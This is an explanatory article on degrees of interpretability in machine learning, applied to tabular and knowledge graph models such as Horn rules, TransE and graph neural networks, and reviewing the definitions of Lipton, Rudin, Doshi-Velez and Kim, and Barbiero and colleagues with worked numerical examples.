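# Degrees of interpretability in machine learning, and how they apply to relational and knowledge graph models

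## Feature tables, knowledge graphs and the models trained on them

Interpretability in machine learning concerns how well a person can understand a model or its outputs, although researchers have no agreed definition. They do broadly accept that some models are more interpretable than others. For example, a person can follow a decision tree with five branches from top to bottom, but not a neural network with millions of parameters. Researchers designed many familiar explanation methods for tabular data. But much of what people know about the world consists of links between things, which fit badly into a table and are commonly stored in knowledge graphs.

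### Models of tables

In a feature table, each row is a case and each column a named feature. A bank's table of past loans might have one row per borrower, with columns for income, age and existing debt, and a last column for the loan's outcome. A learning algorithm fits a model to these rows, and the bank applies the model to new applicants. The task is regression if the output is a number, such as the amount the bank should expect to lose, and classification if it is a label, such as "repays" or "defaults". *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) describes this mapping from a vector of features to a class label or regression score as the traditional arrangement in machine learning. People want to understand such models for different reasons, and one explanation may not serve them all. The bank's risk officers want to check the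 model before they rely on it. A rejected applicant who wants to contest the decision needs to know what it was based on. An engineer who notices that the model does badly on young borrowers wants to debug it, and an economist might hope to learn from it why people default.

The loan model processes one row at a time. Researchers who come to machine learning from logic call such models propositional. *Propositionalization and Embeddings*, a 2020 work on turning relational data into tables, describes the format these models require as a single table with one row per instance and one column per feature. The loan model can't use the outcome of one borrower's loan when assessing her brother's application unless somebody adds a column for it.

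### Knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph is a set of facts, each linking two entities by a named relation and usually written as a triple, (subject, relation, object). To record that Leonard Nimoy played Spock in Star Trek, Nickel and colleagues write triples such as (LeonardNimoy, played, Spock) and (Spock, characterIn, StarTrek). The object of one triple can be the subject of another, so the facts form a network whose nodes are entities and whose labelled arrows are relations. In 2015 Freebase, a public knowledge graph, held 637 million facts about 40 million entities.

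Four facts are enough to show how the models work:

- (Ana, parent, Ben), meaning that Ben is a parent of Ana
- (Ben, religion, Catholic)
- (Ana, spouse, Dan)
- (Dan, religion, Catholic)

Link prediction is the task of ranking the entities that could fill the gap in a query such as (Ana, religion, ?). The subject can also be the missing entity. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues, 2025) gives the example (?, treats, Diabetes), to which one answer is insulin. It also notes that predictions from biomedical graphs, together with explanations of them, can help scientists plan laboratory experiments.

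The graph has no triple for Ana's religion. On the closed-world reading, a missing triple is false, so Ana has no religion. On the open-world reading, it is unknown, so she may be Catholic, Mormon or not religious. The open-world reading is usually more sensible, because a graph can omit true facts. According to Nickel and colleagues, Freebase lacked a place of birth for 71% of the people in it, even though its schema made that entry mandatory. *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues, 2022) says that most real knowledge graphs follow the open-world reading. Such a graph typically contains few or no facts marked as false, so whoever trains a model on it has to invent triples to use as false examples, and some of these may be true.

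### Relational models and Horn rules

In a table with one row per person, Ana's religion, the value to be predicted, would be blank in her row. The useful evidence is in other people's rows. A relational model is one whose predictions about a thing depend on its links to other things, so it can use what the graph records about Ben and Dan.

One can add columns to Ana's row for "parent's religion" and "spouse's religion". This conversion, called propositionalization, is well-established. *Transformers Meet Relational Databases*, a 2024 work on learning from linked tables, describes it as the method that has traditionally dominated industry and says that the resulting models typically perform very well, but that the conversion necessarily loses information. For example, if Ana had two parents of different religions and had married twice, each column would have to hold a count or a majority,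 and the table would no longer show which relative had which religion. Someone also has to decide in advance whether grandparents and in-laws get columns. Adding columns creates more blanks, since few people have an entry in all of them. *A logic-based relational learning approach to relation extraction*, a 2020 work on extracting facts from text, describes this sparseness as a serious problem for propositional learners.

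A Horn rule states a relational pattern directly. It is an if-then rule with variables, one or more conditions and a single conclusion, for example:

*If y is a parent of x and y has religion z, then x has religion z.*

With Ana as x, Ben as y and Catholic as z, the rule answers the query. A second rule with "spouse" in place of "parent" gives the same answer through Dan. Each rule corresponds to a path in the graph, which for the first rule runs from Ana to Ben to Catholic, and a person can check every step. The rules don't refer to specific people, so they also apply to families added to the graph later.

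Some rules hold without exception, such as the rule that a country's capital lies in that country, which Bianchi, Rossiello and colleagues (2020) mention in *Knowledge Graph Embeddings and Explainable AI*. The rule about parents does have exceptions. So does an example in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction* by Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016), since John may be born in Athens, which is in Greece, without being a Greek national. Rule-based systems therefore often attach a weight to each rule and add the weights up.

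Gusmão, Correia and colleagues (2018) did this on part of Freebase in *Interpreting Embedding Models of Knowledge Bases*, using weighted rules to stand in for a less readable model. One of their cases is very close to Ana's. The triple links Francis II of the Two Sicilies to the Roman Catholic Church by the relation "religion". The rule about parents contributes a weight of 2.46, and two rules about spouses (one for each direction of the link) contribute 1.95 and 1.91. With a constant of 1.02, the total is about 7.33. The logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, converts this to 0.999. In another case, where the triple gave a man's religion as Mormonism, the only rule that applied was that some person of the same gender has that religion. Gusmão and colleagues remark that this is not a valid rationale, which nobody would have noticed without a rule to read.

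### TransE, an embedding model

A knowledge graph embedding contains no rules. It gives every entity and every relation its own learned numbers, usually a vector, and scores a triple by a formula on those vectors. The formula in TransE, which Bordes, Usunier and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, treats a relation as a movement through space. Start at the subject, add the relation's vector, and for a true triple you should land near the object. The score is minus the distance by which you miss:

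score(subject, relation, object) = −‖subject + relation − object‖

Suppose each vector has two numbers, with these invented values: Ana is (0.2, 0.1), religion is (1.0, 0.5), Catholic is (1.1, 0.7) and Mormon is (0.3, 1.5). Ana plus religion is (1.2, 0.6). Catholic differs from that sum by 0.1 in each coordinate, a distance of √(0.01 + 0.01), or 0.14. Mormon differs by 0.9 in each, a distance of √(0.81 + 0.81), or 1.27. Catholic therefore scores −0.14 and Mormon −1.27, so Catholic ranks first.

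Vectors in real models are longer. Bordes and colleagues trained a TransE model with 0.81 million parameters on a Freebase extract of 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations, which is about fifty numbers for each entity and relation. Bianchi and colleagues give 100 to 1,000 as the usual range.

The numbers come from training, which begins with random vectors. At each step the procedure takes a known triple, say (Dan, religion, Catholic), and corrupts it by replacing the subject or the object with a random entity, which might give (Dan, religion, Mormon). It then computes a loss for the pair:

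loss = max(0, margin + distance of the true triple − distance of the corrupted one)

If the corrupted triple is already further off than the true one by at least the margin, the loss is zero and the vectors stay where they are. Otherwise the procedure shifts them slightly, so that the true triple fits better and the corrupted one worse. Bordes and colleagues also rescale every entity's vector to length 1, since otherwise longer vectors alone could bring the loss down. (Ana's numbers ignore this, to keep the arithmetic short.)

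The facts about Ben and Dan affect the model only during training. Repeated shifts bring both men's vectors close to the point from which adding the "religion" vector leads to Catholic, and Ana's links to them can bring her vector close to it as well. After training, the calculation for Ana's query uses only the vectors of Ana, religion and the candidate answer, not the triples. Deleting the facts about Ben's and Dan's religion at that stage would therefore leave the distances at 0.14 and 1.27.

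The formula is known to handle relations with several correct objects poorly. If Ana has two parents in the graph, Ana plus "parent" should equal both parents' vectors, so training pushes those vectors together whether or not the parents have anything else in common. DistMult instead multiplies the three vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. With the same numbers, used here only to illustrate the arithmetic, it gives 0.2 × 1.0 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.255 for Catholic and 0.135 for Mormon. Because multiplication does not depend on order, DistMult has to give (Ana, parent, Ben) and (Ben, parent, Ana) the same score. Trouillon and colleagues tested this on an artificial graph of 30 entities with one relation that always runs both ways and one that never does, and DistMult predicted only the first correctly. Their own model, ComplEx, uses complex numbers and flips the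 sign of the imaginary part of the object's vector before multiplying, so the score can change when the subject and object are swapped.

### Rank, Hits@k and mean reciprocal rank

To test a link prediction model, researchers hold back some true triples, hide the entity at one end of each, and have the model score every entity as a candidate. The rank is the position of the correct answer in the sorted list, so 1 is best. Suppose the correct answers to three queries have ranks 1, 4 and 20.

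Hits@k is the share of queries whose correct answer ranks k or better. For three queries with ranks of 1, 4 and 20, Hits@1 is one third and Hits@10 is two thirds. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of one divided by the rank, here (1 + 0.25 + 0.05) / 3, or 0.43. Both measures depend mostly on whether correct answers rank near the top. If the third answer fell from rank 20 to rank 200, Hits@10 would not change and the mean reciprocal rank would fall only to 0.42, while the average rank would rise from about 8 to about 68.

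A query can have more than one right answer. If the query is (?, religion, Catholic) and Ana is the held-back answer, a good model may rank Ben and Dan ahead of her, which puts her at rank 3 even though all three answers are correct. Bordes and colleagues proposed removing the other known true answers from the list before counting, which puts Ana at rank 1. This "filtered" rank is now standard. On the Freebase extract, filtering raised TransE's Hits@10 from 34.9% to 47.1%. However, filtering can only remove answers that the graph records, so in an open-world graph a model may still score lower for ranking a true but unrecorded answer first.

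Scores from graphs of different sizes are hard to compare. One of the graphs that Hoyt and colleagues use has 14 entities, so ranking them all at random would put the right answer in the top ten about 71% of the time. On a graph of 40,000 entities, a random ranking would almost never do so.

### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network takes the graph's facts as input each time it makes a prediction, and computes each node's representation from those of its neighbours. A knowledge graph embedding uses the facts only during training, then predicts from the numbers it learned.

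*Neural Bellman-Ford Networks* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a network called NBFNet. For Ana, the network starts at her node and passes a vector along each link. After one round, Ben and Dan have vectors. After two rounds, vectors from both of them have reached Catholic, where the network combines them into a score. Deleting the triple about Ben's religion removes one of the two contributions from the next prediction, with no retraining.

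The difference also matters for entities added to the graph after training, because an embedding model has no trained vectors for them. In *THOR*, a 2026 work on graphs whose facts carry extra qualifiers, three methods that rely on trained embeddings had to start from random vectors for unseen entities and relations, and scored very low. Horn rules avoid this problem because they are independent of specific entities, according to *QORH*, a 2026 work on rule-based link prediction. NBFNet can also handle entities absent from training, and Zhu and colleagues report that it beat earlier methods on graphs seen in training too, with an average relative gain of 18% in Hits@1. Yet in 2025 Lonardi and colleagues still described embedding models as the state of the art for the task.

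The two families overlap somewhat. Some graph neural networks learn a separate vector for every node when the nodes have no features, and Zhu and colleagues point out that these networks, like embeddings, work only on the graph they were trained on.

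## The view that interpretability is transparency of the model

On one common view, a model is interpretable if a person can inspect and understand its workings. Researchers usually call this property transparency.

The main argument for this view is that a transparent model is its own explanation. A separate explanation may be wrong about the model, whereas someone who reads the model sees the calculation that produces the output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defends the view for fields such as criminal justice and medicine. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to weigh separately. Rudin thinks many judges may not know about this omission, which they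 would see if they could read the model.

A short, readable model also makes input errors easier to catch. COMPAS depends on more than 130 factors, which people enter into a survey. If 1% of the entries contain a typing error, and the errors are independent, about 73% of surveys contain at least one. With three inputs, about 3% would, and the defendant could check all three.

Transparency can also show in advance where a model will fail. Newton's law of gravity divides by the square of the distance between two bodies, so anyone who knows the formula can tell that it will break down as the distance approaches zero. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses this example and points out that this limitation would be unclear in a less interpretable model.

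Finally, a claim of transparency is easier to prove. According to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), researchers can show directly that a model is transparent in a given sense. If they offer a post-hoc explanation, meaning an account produced after training by some means other than reading the model, they have to state its objective and give evidence that the explanation meets it.

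### Lipton's three notions

Lipton thinks claims about interpretability mean little without a definition of the term. He distinguishes three notions of transparency, which apply to the whole model, its parts and its training algorithm.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Small decision trees are simulatable, unlike large neural networks. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but he argues that because human cognition is limited, people's thresholds can differ by several orders of magnitude at most.

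Decomposability requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. A decision tree is decomposable if its nodes stand for descriptions such as "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A linear model with familiar features is also decomposable, since each weight gives the strength of the association between a feature and the output, but one with anonymous or heavily engineered features is not. Lipton warns that even readable weights can mislead. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

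Algorithmic transparency means that people understand how the training procedure behaves. For linear models, researchers can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen data. This guarantee would matter to a bank that retrains its loan model automatically every night. Deep learning lacks algorithmic transparency. Its training methods work well in practice, but Lipton says that researchers do not understand why and cannot guarantee that they will work on a new problem.

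### Counting the steps

Suppose a bank wants to predict how much it will lose on a loan, and has three models to choose from.

The first is a decision tree of depth 3. Each prediction takes three yes-or-no comparisons, such as whether a borrower's debt exceeds $20,000, and the answers lead to one of eight predicted amounts.

The second is a linear model with 1,000 coefficients. A person has to multiply each of 1,000 features by its coefficient, then add the products and a constant, which takes 2,000 steps.

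The third is a neural network with three inputs (income, age and debt) and four hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by three weights, adds the products and a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. That is seven steps per unit, or 28 for all four. The output needs another four multiplications and four additions, for a total of 36 steps.

| Model | Numbers stored in the model | Steps for one prediction | Time at ten seconds per step |
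|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, depth 3 | 15 | 3 | 30 seconds |
| Neural network, 4 hidden units | 21 | 36 | 6 minutes |
| Linear model, 1,000 coefficients | 1,001 | 2,000 | about 5.5 hours |

Lipton says that linear models with enough features, unwieldy rule lists and deep trees could all be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network, contrary to the common belief that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. For example, a person could work through the network in minutes but need most of a working day for the linear model.

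The comparison depends on the sizes of the models. A linear model with the same three inputs as the network would take six steps, and a network with four hidden units and 1,000 inputs would take more than 8,000. So Lipton's argument shows that the type of model alone doesn't determine how easy it is to simulate, not that networks are easier to simulate than linear models of the same data.

Which model ranks as more transparent also depends on the notion of transparency used. Each of the linear model's coefficients may be easy to read. For example, one might show that an extra $1,000 of debt adds $40 to the expected loss. The network's hidden units mix income, age and debt into quantities that have no name. The linear model is therefore more decomposable and more algorithmically transparent than the network, although it is much harder to simulate.

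Even a single model can be simulatable by one measure and not by another. A tree of depth 20 needs at most 20 comparisons for one borrower, fewer steps than the network takes, but it can have over a million leaves. Lipton suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a prediction.

The same count can be made for TransE, the embedding model that scores triples by distance. In Bordes and colleagues' Freebase model, which uses fifty numbers per vector, one score takes about 200 steps. But answering a query means ranking all 14,951 entities, which takes about 2.2 million steps, or more than eight months at ten seconds a step. The model is therefore far from simulatable, even though its formula is short enough to memorise. It isn't decomposable either, because nothing in training gives the individual numbers in an entity's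 vector a meaning a person could name.

### Whether the notions form levels

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, turned Lipton's notions into nested levels, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable, and a decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. This has the advantage of placing models on a single scale, with small decision trees at the top. A tree too large for a person to work through is only decomposable, and one that is larger still and uses complex relations between features is only algorithmically transparent. Multi-layer neural networks and tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many trees, have none of the three properties.

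Lipton's text doesn't support the nesting, since he never claims that one notion implies another. A later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, published in Communications of the ACM, sets out the three notions in nearly the same words. Lipton also describes a trade-off between algorithmic transparency and decomposability. To match the accuracy of a deep network, a linear model often needs heavily engineered features that are hard to understand, while the network can work from raw data. If every decomposable model were also algorithmically transparent, choosing a decomposable model would not mean giving up algorithmic transparency. Lipton's example is not a complete counterexample, because he says that the network's inputs are meaningful but doesn't say that its weights are.

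The small loan network is a clearer example. A person can work through it in six minutes, so it is simulatable, which is supposed to be the most demanding standard. But it fails the two easier standards, because its hidden units have no intuitive meaning and its training has no more guarantees than that of a large network.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues avoid this result because they changed the definitions. They describe algorithmic transparency as the user's ability to understand how the model gets from input to output. Anyone who has simulated a model presumably has this ability. Their example, the error surface of a linear model, still concerns training, however. They also treat simulatability as something added to a model that is already decomposable. The nesting holds more or less automatically under these definitions, but the notions it orders are no longer Lipton's.

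It also doesn't rank models consistently by size. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues count a single perceptron, a network with one unit, as simulatable, but they assign no level to multi-layer networks, however small. So the loan network with 21 numbers would rank below a tree with thousands of nodes.

Their version of algorithmic transparency has since spread. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, cite Lipton for the three notions but define algorithmic transparency as the openness of the mathematical process from input to output. The term can therefore refer to either how a model is trained or how it makes predictions.

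### Interpretability as a constraint on training

Rudin proposes to build interpretability into a model from the start. She thinks interpretability can have no all-purpose definition, because what makes a model understandable depends on the field. Usually, though, an interpretable model is constrained in form so that it is useful to people or respects what they know about the subject. For example, a medical model might have to predict a higher risk whenever blood pressure rises.

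For tables with meaningful columns, a common constraint is to keep the model small. Rudin writes this into the quantity that training minimises:

*share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model*

The size might be the number of leaves in a tree. λ (lambda) is the amount of training accuracy that the designer would give up to make the model one leaf smaller. If λ is 0.01, a leaf has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. A tree with 5 leaves that misclassifies 12% of cases then scores 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17, and a tree with 12 leaves that misclassifies 9% scores 0.09 + 0.12 = 0.21. Training minimizes the score, so it selects the smaller tree. If λ were 0.001, the scores would be 0.125 and 0.102, and training would select the larger tree.

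Finding the model with the lowest score is hard because the number of possible models is enormous. Older algorithms build a tree one question at a time and may end up with 200 conditions where 5 would do. The CORELS algorithm uses mathematical results to rule out most candidates without examining them. On data about arrests in Broward County, Florida, it found the lowest-scoring rule list in under a minute. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest.

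Other fields need other constraints. Doctors have long used scoring systems, in which a patient gets a few points for each risk factor. RiskSLIM learns such systems from data, restricting the points to whole numbers between −10 and 10. Limiting the number of pixels would make no sense for photographs, so Rudin instead describes a network for recognising birds that compares parts of a picture with typical parts it has learned from training images, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. The network adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species, so the comparisons a user sees are part of the calculation.

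The bird network is interpretable in Rudin's sense, though not simulatable in Lipton's. Its last step is easy to follow, but the similarities come from a deep network that nobody could work through by hand. Rudin allows for such differences of degree, describing a spectrum from fully transparent models, in which people understand how all the variables are jointly related, to models with only light constraints.

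### The trade-off with accuracy

The usual objection is that constraining a model reduces its accuracy. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accept that a model's performance trades off against its transparency. Lipton warns that, as a result, a transparent model might win doctors' trust in the short term but hinder the longer-term goal of better health care.

Rudin calls it a myth that the trade-off is *necessary*. She says that on well-prepared structured data with meaningful features, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex models and much simpler ones. She criticises a well-known diagram of the trade-off, from a US defence research programme, because its axes have no units and it is not based on data.

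Rudin's own experience suggests otherwise. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find and correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. In a 2018 contest on credit scoring, the organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well on the data, and a team that included her won a prize with one.

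Rudin's comparison of CORELS with COMPAS shows that a simple model can match an expensive product, but not that it can match the best complex model. CORELS's three rules have similar error rates to COMPAS on the Broward County data, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. To show that simple models can match the best complex ones, she relies on other studies of repeat offending, in which interpretable and standard machine learning methods were about equally accurate.

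Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models. Because any dataset is finite, many different models may fit it almost equally well. She calls the set of all models within a chosen margin of the best accuracy the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes some functions that a simpler model can approximate closely, and that simpler model may then be in the set too. This seems plausible for noisy data such as arrest records. But she only suspects that large Rashomon sets are common, and the argument doesn't guarantee that any particular dataset has an accurate simple model.

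Gambhir and colleagues describe a trade-off between interpretability and expressivity, which is the range of functions a model can approximate. This is compatible with Rudin's position. A neural network can represent many curves that a linear model cannot, but the extra range will not improve the predictions if the pattern in the data is a straight line. Gambhir and colleagues suggest that the best model for a scientific purpose is often the most interpretable one that is just expressive enough.

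The most extensive recent evidence on interpretable models comes from Billa and colleagues, who tested nine methods for regression and seven for classification on 216 real tabular datasets. They included no black-box models, so their results cannot show how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model instead of a deep network. On that question they cite a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, which they describe as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

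The results show that interpretable models differ considerably in performance. On regression tasks, Explainable Boosting Machines and symbolic regression did best, while ordinary decision trees and plain linear models did worse. Explainable Boosting Machines learn a separate curve for each feature and add the curves up, sometimes with terms for pairs of features. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula. On classification tasks the ranking was not stable, except that Explainable Boosting Machines had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did poorly.

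Lipton's categories did not predict these results. Billa and colleagues label both symbolic regression and decision trees as simulatable, but only one of them was among the best at regression. Linear models and Explainable Boosting Machines, both labeled decomposable, differed just as much in performance.

However, one method that searches for the smallest accurate tree took up to a hundred times longer to train than the standard algorithm, though it produced much smaller trees with comparable accuracy. Symbolic regression performed less well relative to other methods on larger datasets. Tripling its running time on ten of them made almost no difference, and its formulas stayed short even when there was enough data to support longer ones. Billa and colleagues suspect that its penalty for complexity, the kind that Rudin's λ puts on each extra term, was too strict.

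For tables with meaningful columns, transparent models often seem to be nearly as accurate as opaque ones, though they can take more computing time and expertise to build. This evidence does not extend to knowledge graphs, where the corresponding test is how well rule-based relational models perform compared with embeddings.

### Recovering what a trained network computes

Rudin wants people to choose a readable form before training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead start from an existing network and try to work out what its parameters compute. Gambhir and colleagues describe this as analysing a model's computations in terms of basic mathematical processes, algorithms or circuits.

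For example, a small network might have two inputs, x and y, and two hidden units. The first unit computes x − y and the second y − x, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The network outputs the sum of the two units. For inputs of 7 and 3, the units give 4 and 0, so the output is 4. If the inputs are swapped, the units give 0 and 4, and the output is still 4. Someone who sees only the six weights (1, −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1) can do this arithmetic without knowing what it is for. The mechanistic interpretation is that the network computes the absolute difference between its inputs.

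In Lipton's terms, this makes the network decomposable, since each unit now has a meaning. This work is done after training, but it examines the model itself, so it counts as transparency rather than post-hoc explanation. Lipton acknowledges that the boundary between the two is not absolute. Under the mechanistic usage, a model can become more interpretable over time as researchers understand more of its weights, even though the weights stay the same.

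Real networks are much harder to read. Gambhir and colleagues compare them to a pseudo-random number generator, whose output a person could predict in principle but not in practice. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, compute attention weights that determine how much each piece of text draws on the others. A popular shortcut is to read these weights as a record of the model's reasoning, but Gambhir and colleagues caution that it remains unclear how faithfully such readings reflect the underlying computation.

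### Form, access and documentation

Gambhir and colleagues define interpretability as the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings and how it reaches its output. In their view, it depends mainly on the model's form. Newton's law of gravitation would be equally interpretable if the gravitational constant had a different value, because a reader would still know what the constant does.

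They use a separate word, explainability, for the ability to connect a model with existing scientific knowledge. For instance, astronomers have simple formulas for how the density of dark matter varies within a halo, and they understand how each parameter changes the curve. But they cannot say why halos have that shape, so the formulas are interpretable without being fully explainable.

This emphasis on form leads to different judgments than Lipton's notions do. TransE has a very clear form, since each relation is a movement from one point to another, even though the points' coordinates mean nothing to a reader. Tree ensembles are also disputed. Gambhir and colleagues place them on the more interpretable side of their scale, above deep networks, while Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say they are not transparent at any level.

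Gambhir and colleagues also extend interpretability beyond the mechanistic sense. They argue that people can fully understand a model only if they can query it, see its parameters and code, read how its makers trained it, and retrain it themselves. They therefore put proprietary models that outsiders cannot inspect at the bottom of their scale, even if the models' calculations are simple. Rudin similarly counts a model as a black box if it is secret or too complicated to understand.

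These requirements are hard to reconcile with the idea that interpretability is a property of the model itself. If the owner of COMPAS published it, judges could read it for the first time, but the calculation would not change. Gambhir and colleagues also say that the designer or user decides what they can interpret, and Lipton's "reasonable time" depends on who is doing the arithmetic. Researchers can find out how much a particular person can understand only by testing people.

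## The view that interpretability depends on what a user can predict

Some researchers define interpretability by what a person can do with a model, regardless of how the model is built. According to *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025), one such definition comes from Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), who count a method as interpretable when people can predict its results both correctly and efficiently. On this view, interpretability depends on the user. A risk officer may be able to predict most of the outputs of a bank's loan model, while an applicant can predict very few, so the model is more interpretable to the officer.

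This view is close to Lipton's simulatability, but Lipton asks whether a person can step through the calculation, and a user may predict well without doing that. A loan officer who has seen thousands of the model's decisions might guess the next one correctly without having seen any of its weights. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) borrows a distinction between functional and structural understanding. Knowing that flipping a switch turns on the light is functional understanding, while knowing that the switch closes a circuit is structural and also helps with other circuits. Predicting outputs requires only functional understanding, which may be enough for the loan officer but not for an engineer who has to repair the model.

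Sokol and Flach also reject the division of models into black boxes and the rest. They think understanding lies on a continuous spectrum, and that a person's position on it depends partly on their mental capacity and background knowledge.

### Three kinds of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability more broadly, as the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human. They criticize researchers for mostly relying on a "you'll know it when you see it" standard, and describe three kinds of evaluation that could replace it.

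Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task. To test a diagnostic model, for example, researchers would have doctors diagnose patients with its help and count the errors. As a baseline, they should also measure how much explanations written by other people help the doctors.

Human-grounded evaluation uses a simplified task, often with laypeople, who are cheaper and easier to recruit than doctors. One such task is forward simulation, in which people see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change for the model to give a different one.

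In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers choose a formal stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of leaves in a decision tree, and show that their method does well on it. This requires no experiments with people. Rudin's penalty on model size is one such stand-in. Doshi-Velez and Kim think these measures are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them.

These categories rank the strength of the evidence that a model is interpretable, not how interpretable the model is. Testing a decision tree with doctors instead of counting its leaves gives better support for the claim that the tree is interpretable, but it doesn't make the tree more interpretable.

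Doshi-Velez and Kim leave open which stand-ins suit which applications. They suggest building a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and experimental results in the cells, then searching it for the underlying factors that matter. One such factor may be how much time the user has, since a doctor at a bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may have days. The table would be difficult to fill because every cell needs its own experiment.

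### Agreement between a user and a model

Barbiero and colleagues turned the idea of predicting a model's results into a mathematical definition in 2025. It has three parts: the model *m*, the user's own way of drawing conclusions *h*, and a translation *τ* (tau) from the model's variables into the user's terms. To test a model on an input *x*:

1. Translate the input into the user's terms and let the user infer the answer.
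2. Run the model on the original input and translate its output.
3. Compare the two answers.

The model is interpretable to that user if the answers match for every possible input:

*h(τ(x)) = τ(m(x))*

Barbiero and colleagues call this property inference equivariance.

Suppose a loan model has four yes-or-no inputs, which makes 16 possible applicants. The inputs record whether an applicant has a job, has defaulted before, has high debt and owns a home. The model predicts repayment only for people who have a job, no past default and low debt, and it ignores home ownership. A loan officer hasn't noticed the role of debt, so she expects the model to predict repayment for anyone with a job and no past default.

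| Applicant | Number of inputs | Officer's answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job, no past default, low debt | 2 | Repays | Repays |
| Job, no past default, high debt | 2 | Repays | Defaults |
| Everyone else | 12 | Defaults | Defaults |

For example, the model might receive the input (1, 0, 1, 0), which translates as "has a job, no past default, high debt, rents". The officer infers "repays", but the model outputs 0, which translates as "defaults". The two answers also differ if the same applicant owns her home, but they match on the other 14 inputs.

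Since the answers match on only some inputs, Barbiero and colleagues would call the model partially interpretable to this officer. They therefore describe interpretability as a spectrum.

It is less clear how to measure a model's position on that spectrum, because a useful measure would have to allow for lucky guesses and for how often each input occurs. The share of inputs on which the answers match, here 14 out of 16, or 87.5%, does neither. Someone who knows nothing about the model and always answers "defaults" would also match it on 14 inputs. The share also treats all inputs as equally common. If half the bank's applicants have a job, no past default and high debt, the officer will be wrong about half of all applicants.

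### Why checking every input is impractical

The officer could check all 16 rows in a few minutes, but the number of rows doubles with each additional yes-or-no input. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 100 such inputs, so its table has 2^100 rows, or about 10^30. At a billion rows a second, checking them all would take about 40 trillion years. Checking only the training examples would not guarantee a match on new ones. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that verifying their definition directly is intractable.

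Barbiero and colleagues address this by summarising each input with a few concepts, such as "round" or "red". The summary must keep all the information that matters for the output, and once the concepts are known, the pixels must add nothing. A user then has to check only the combinations of concepts, because each check covers every image with the same concepts. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations. Barbiero and colleagues offer a proof that these conditions, together with a suitable translation, are necessary and sufficient for checking the model in fewer steps than the full table needs.

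This makes the step from concepts to output easy to check, but a neural network often does the earlier step of turning pixels into concepts. The user has to trust that the network applies the label "round" to the same things she would, including in images nobody has tested it on. Rudin's bird-recognition network has a similar problem.

The size of the table also matters less if one only wants to know the *degree* of interpretability. A random sample of 400 inputs would usually give the share of matching answers to within about five percentage points, however many rows the table has. Experiments with people similarly ask participants about only some of the possible inputs.

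### Whether every function is interpretable

Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that, in principle, their definition makes any function interpretable, because some user and some translation will always fit. For example, the "user" could be a copy of the model, which would predict it perfectly. Or the translation could turn every input into "an applicant" and every output into "a decision", so that a user who always answers "a decision" would never be wrong. The definition can therefore rule out a function only if the user or the translation is restricted.

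Barbiero and colleagues restrict the translation by requiring it to be sound. They treat a concept as a description together with the set of objects it fits, and a sound translation preserves that set. Translating "red" into the Latin "rubrum" is sound because both words apply to the same things, but translating it into "unum" (one) is not. Translating "repays" into "a decision" is also unsound, because "repays" applies to some applicants and "a decision" applies to all of them.

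A model can be sound even if its labels don't mean what they appear to mean. Suppose a model sorts pictures of the digits 0 and 1 using two internal labels, "unum" for zeros and "nulla" for ones. All the answers match if "unum" is translated as zero and "nulla" as one. But a user who reads the labels as ordinary Latin would mistake the model's zeros for ones and its ones for zeros. Barbiero and colleagues say that choosing the right translation requires extra information. Designers can fix the translation before training, or search for it afterwards by probing the model.

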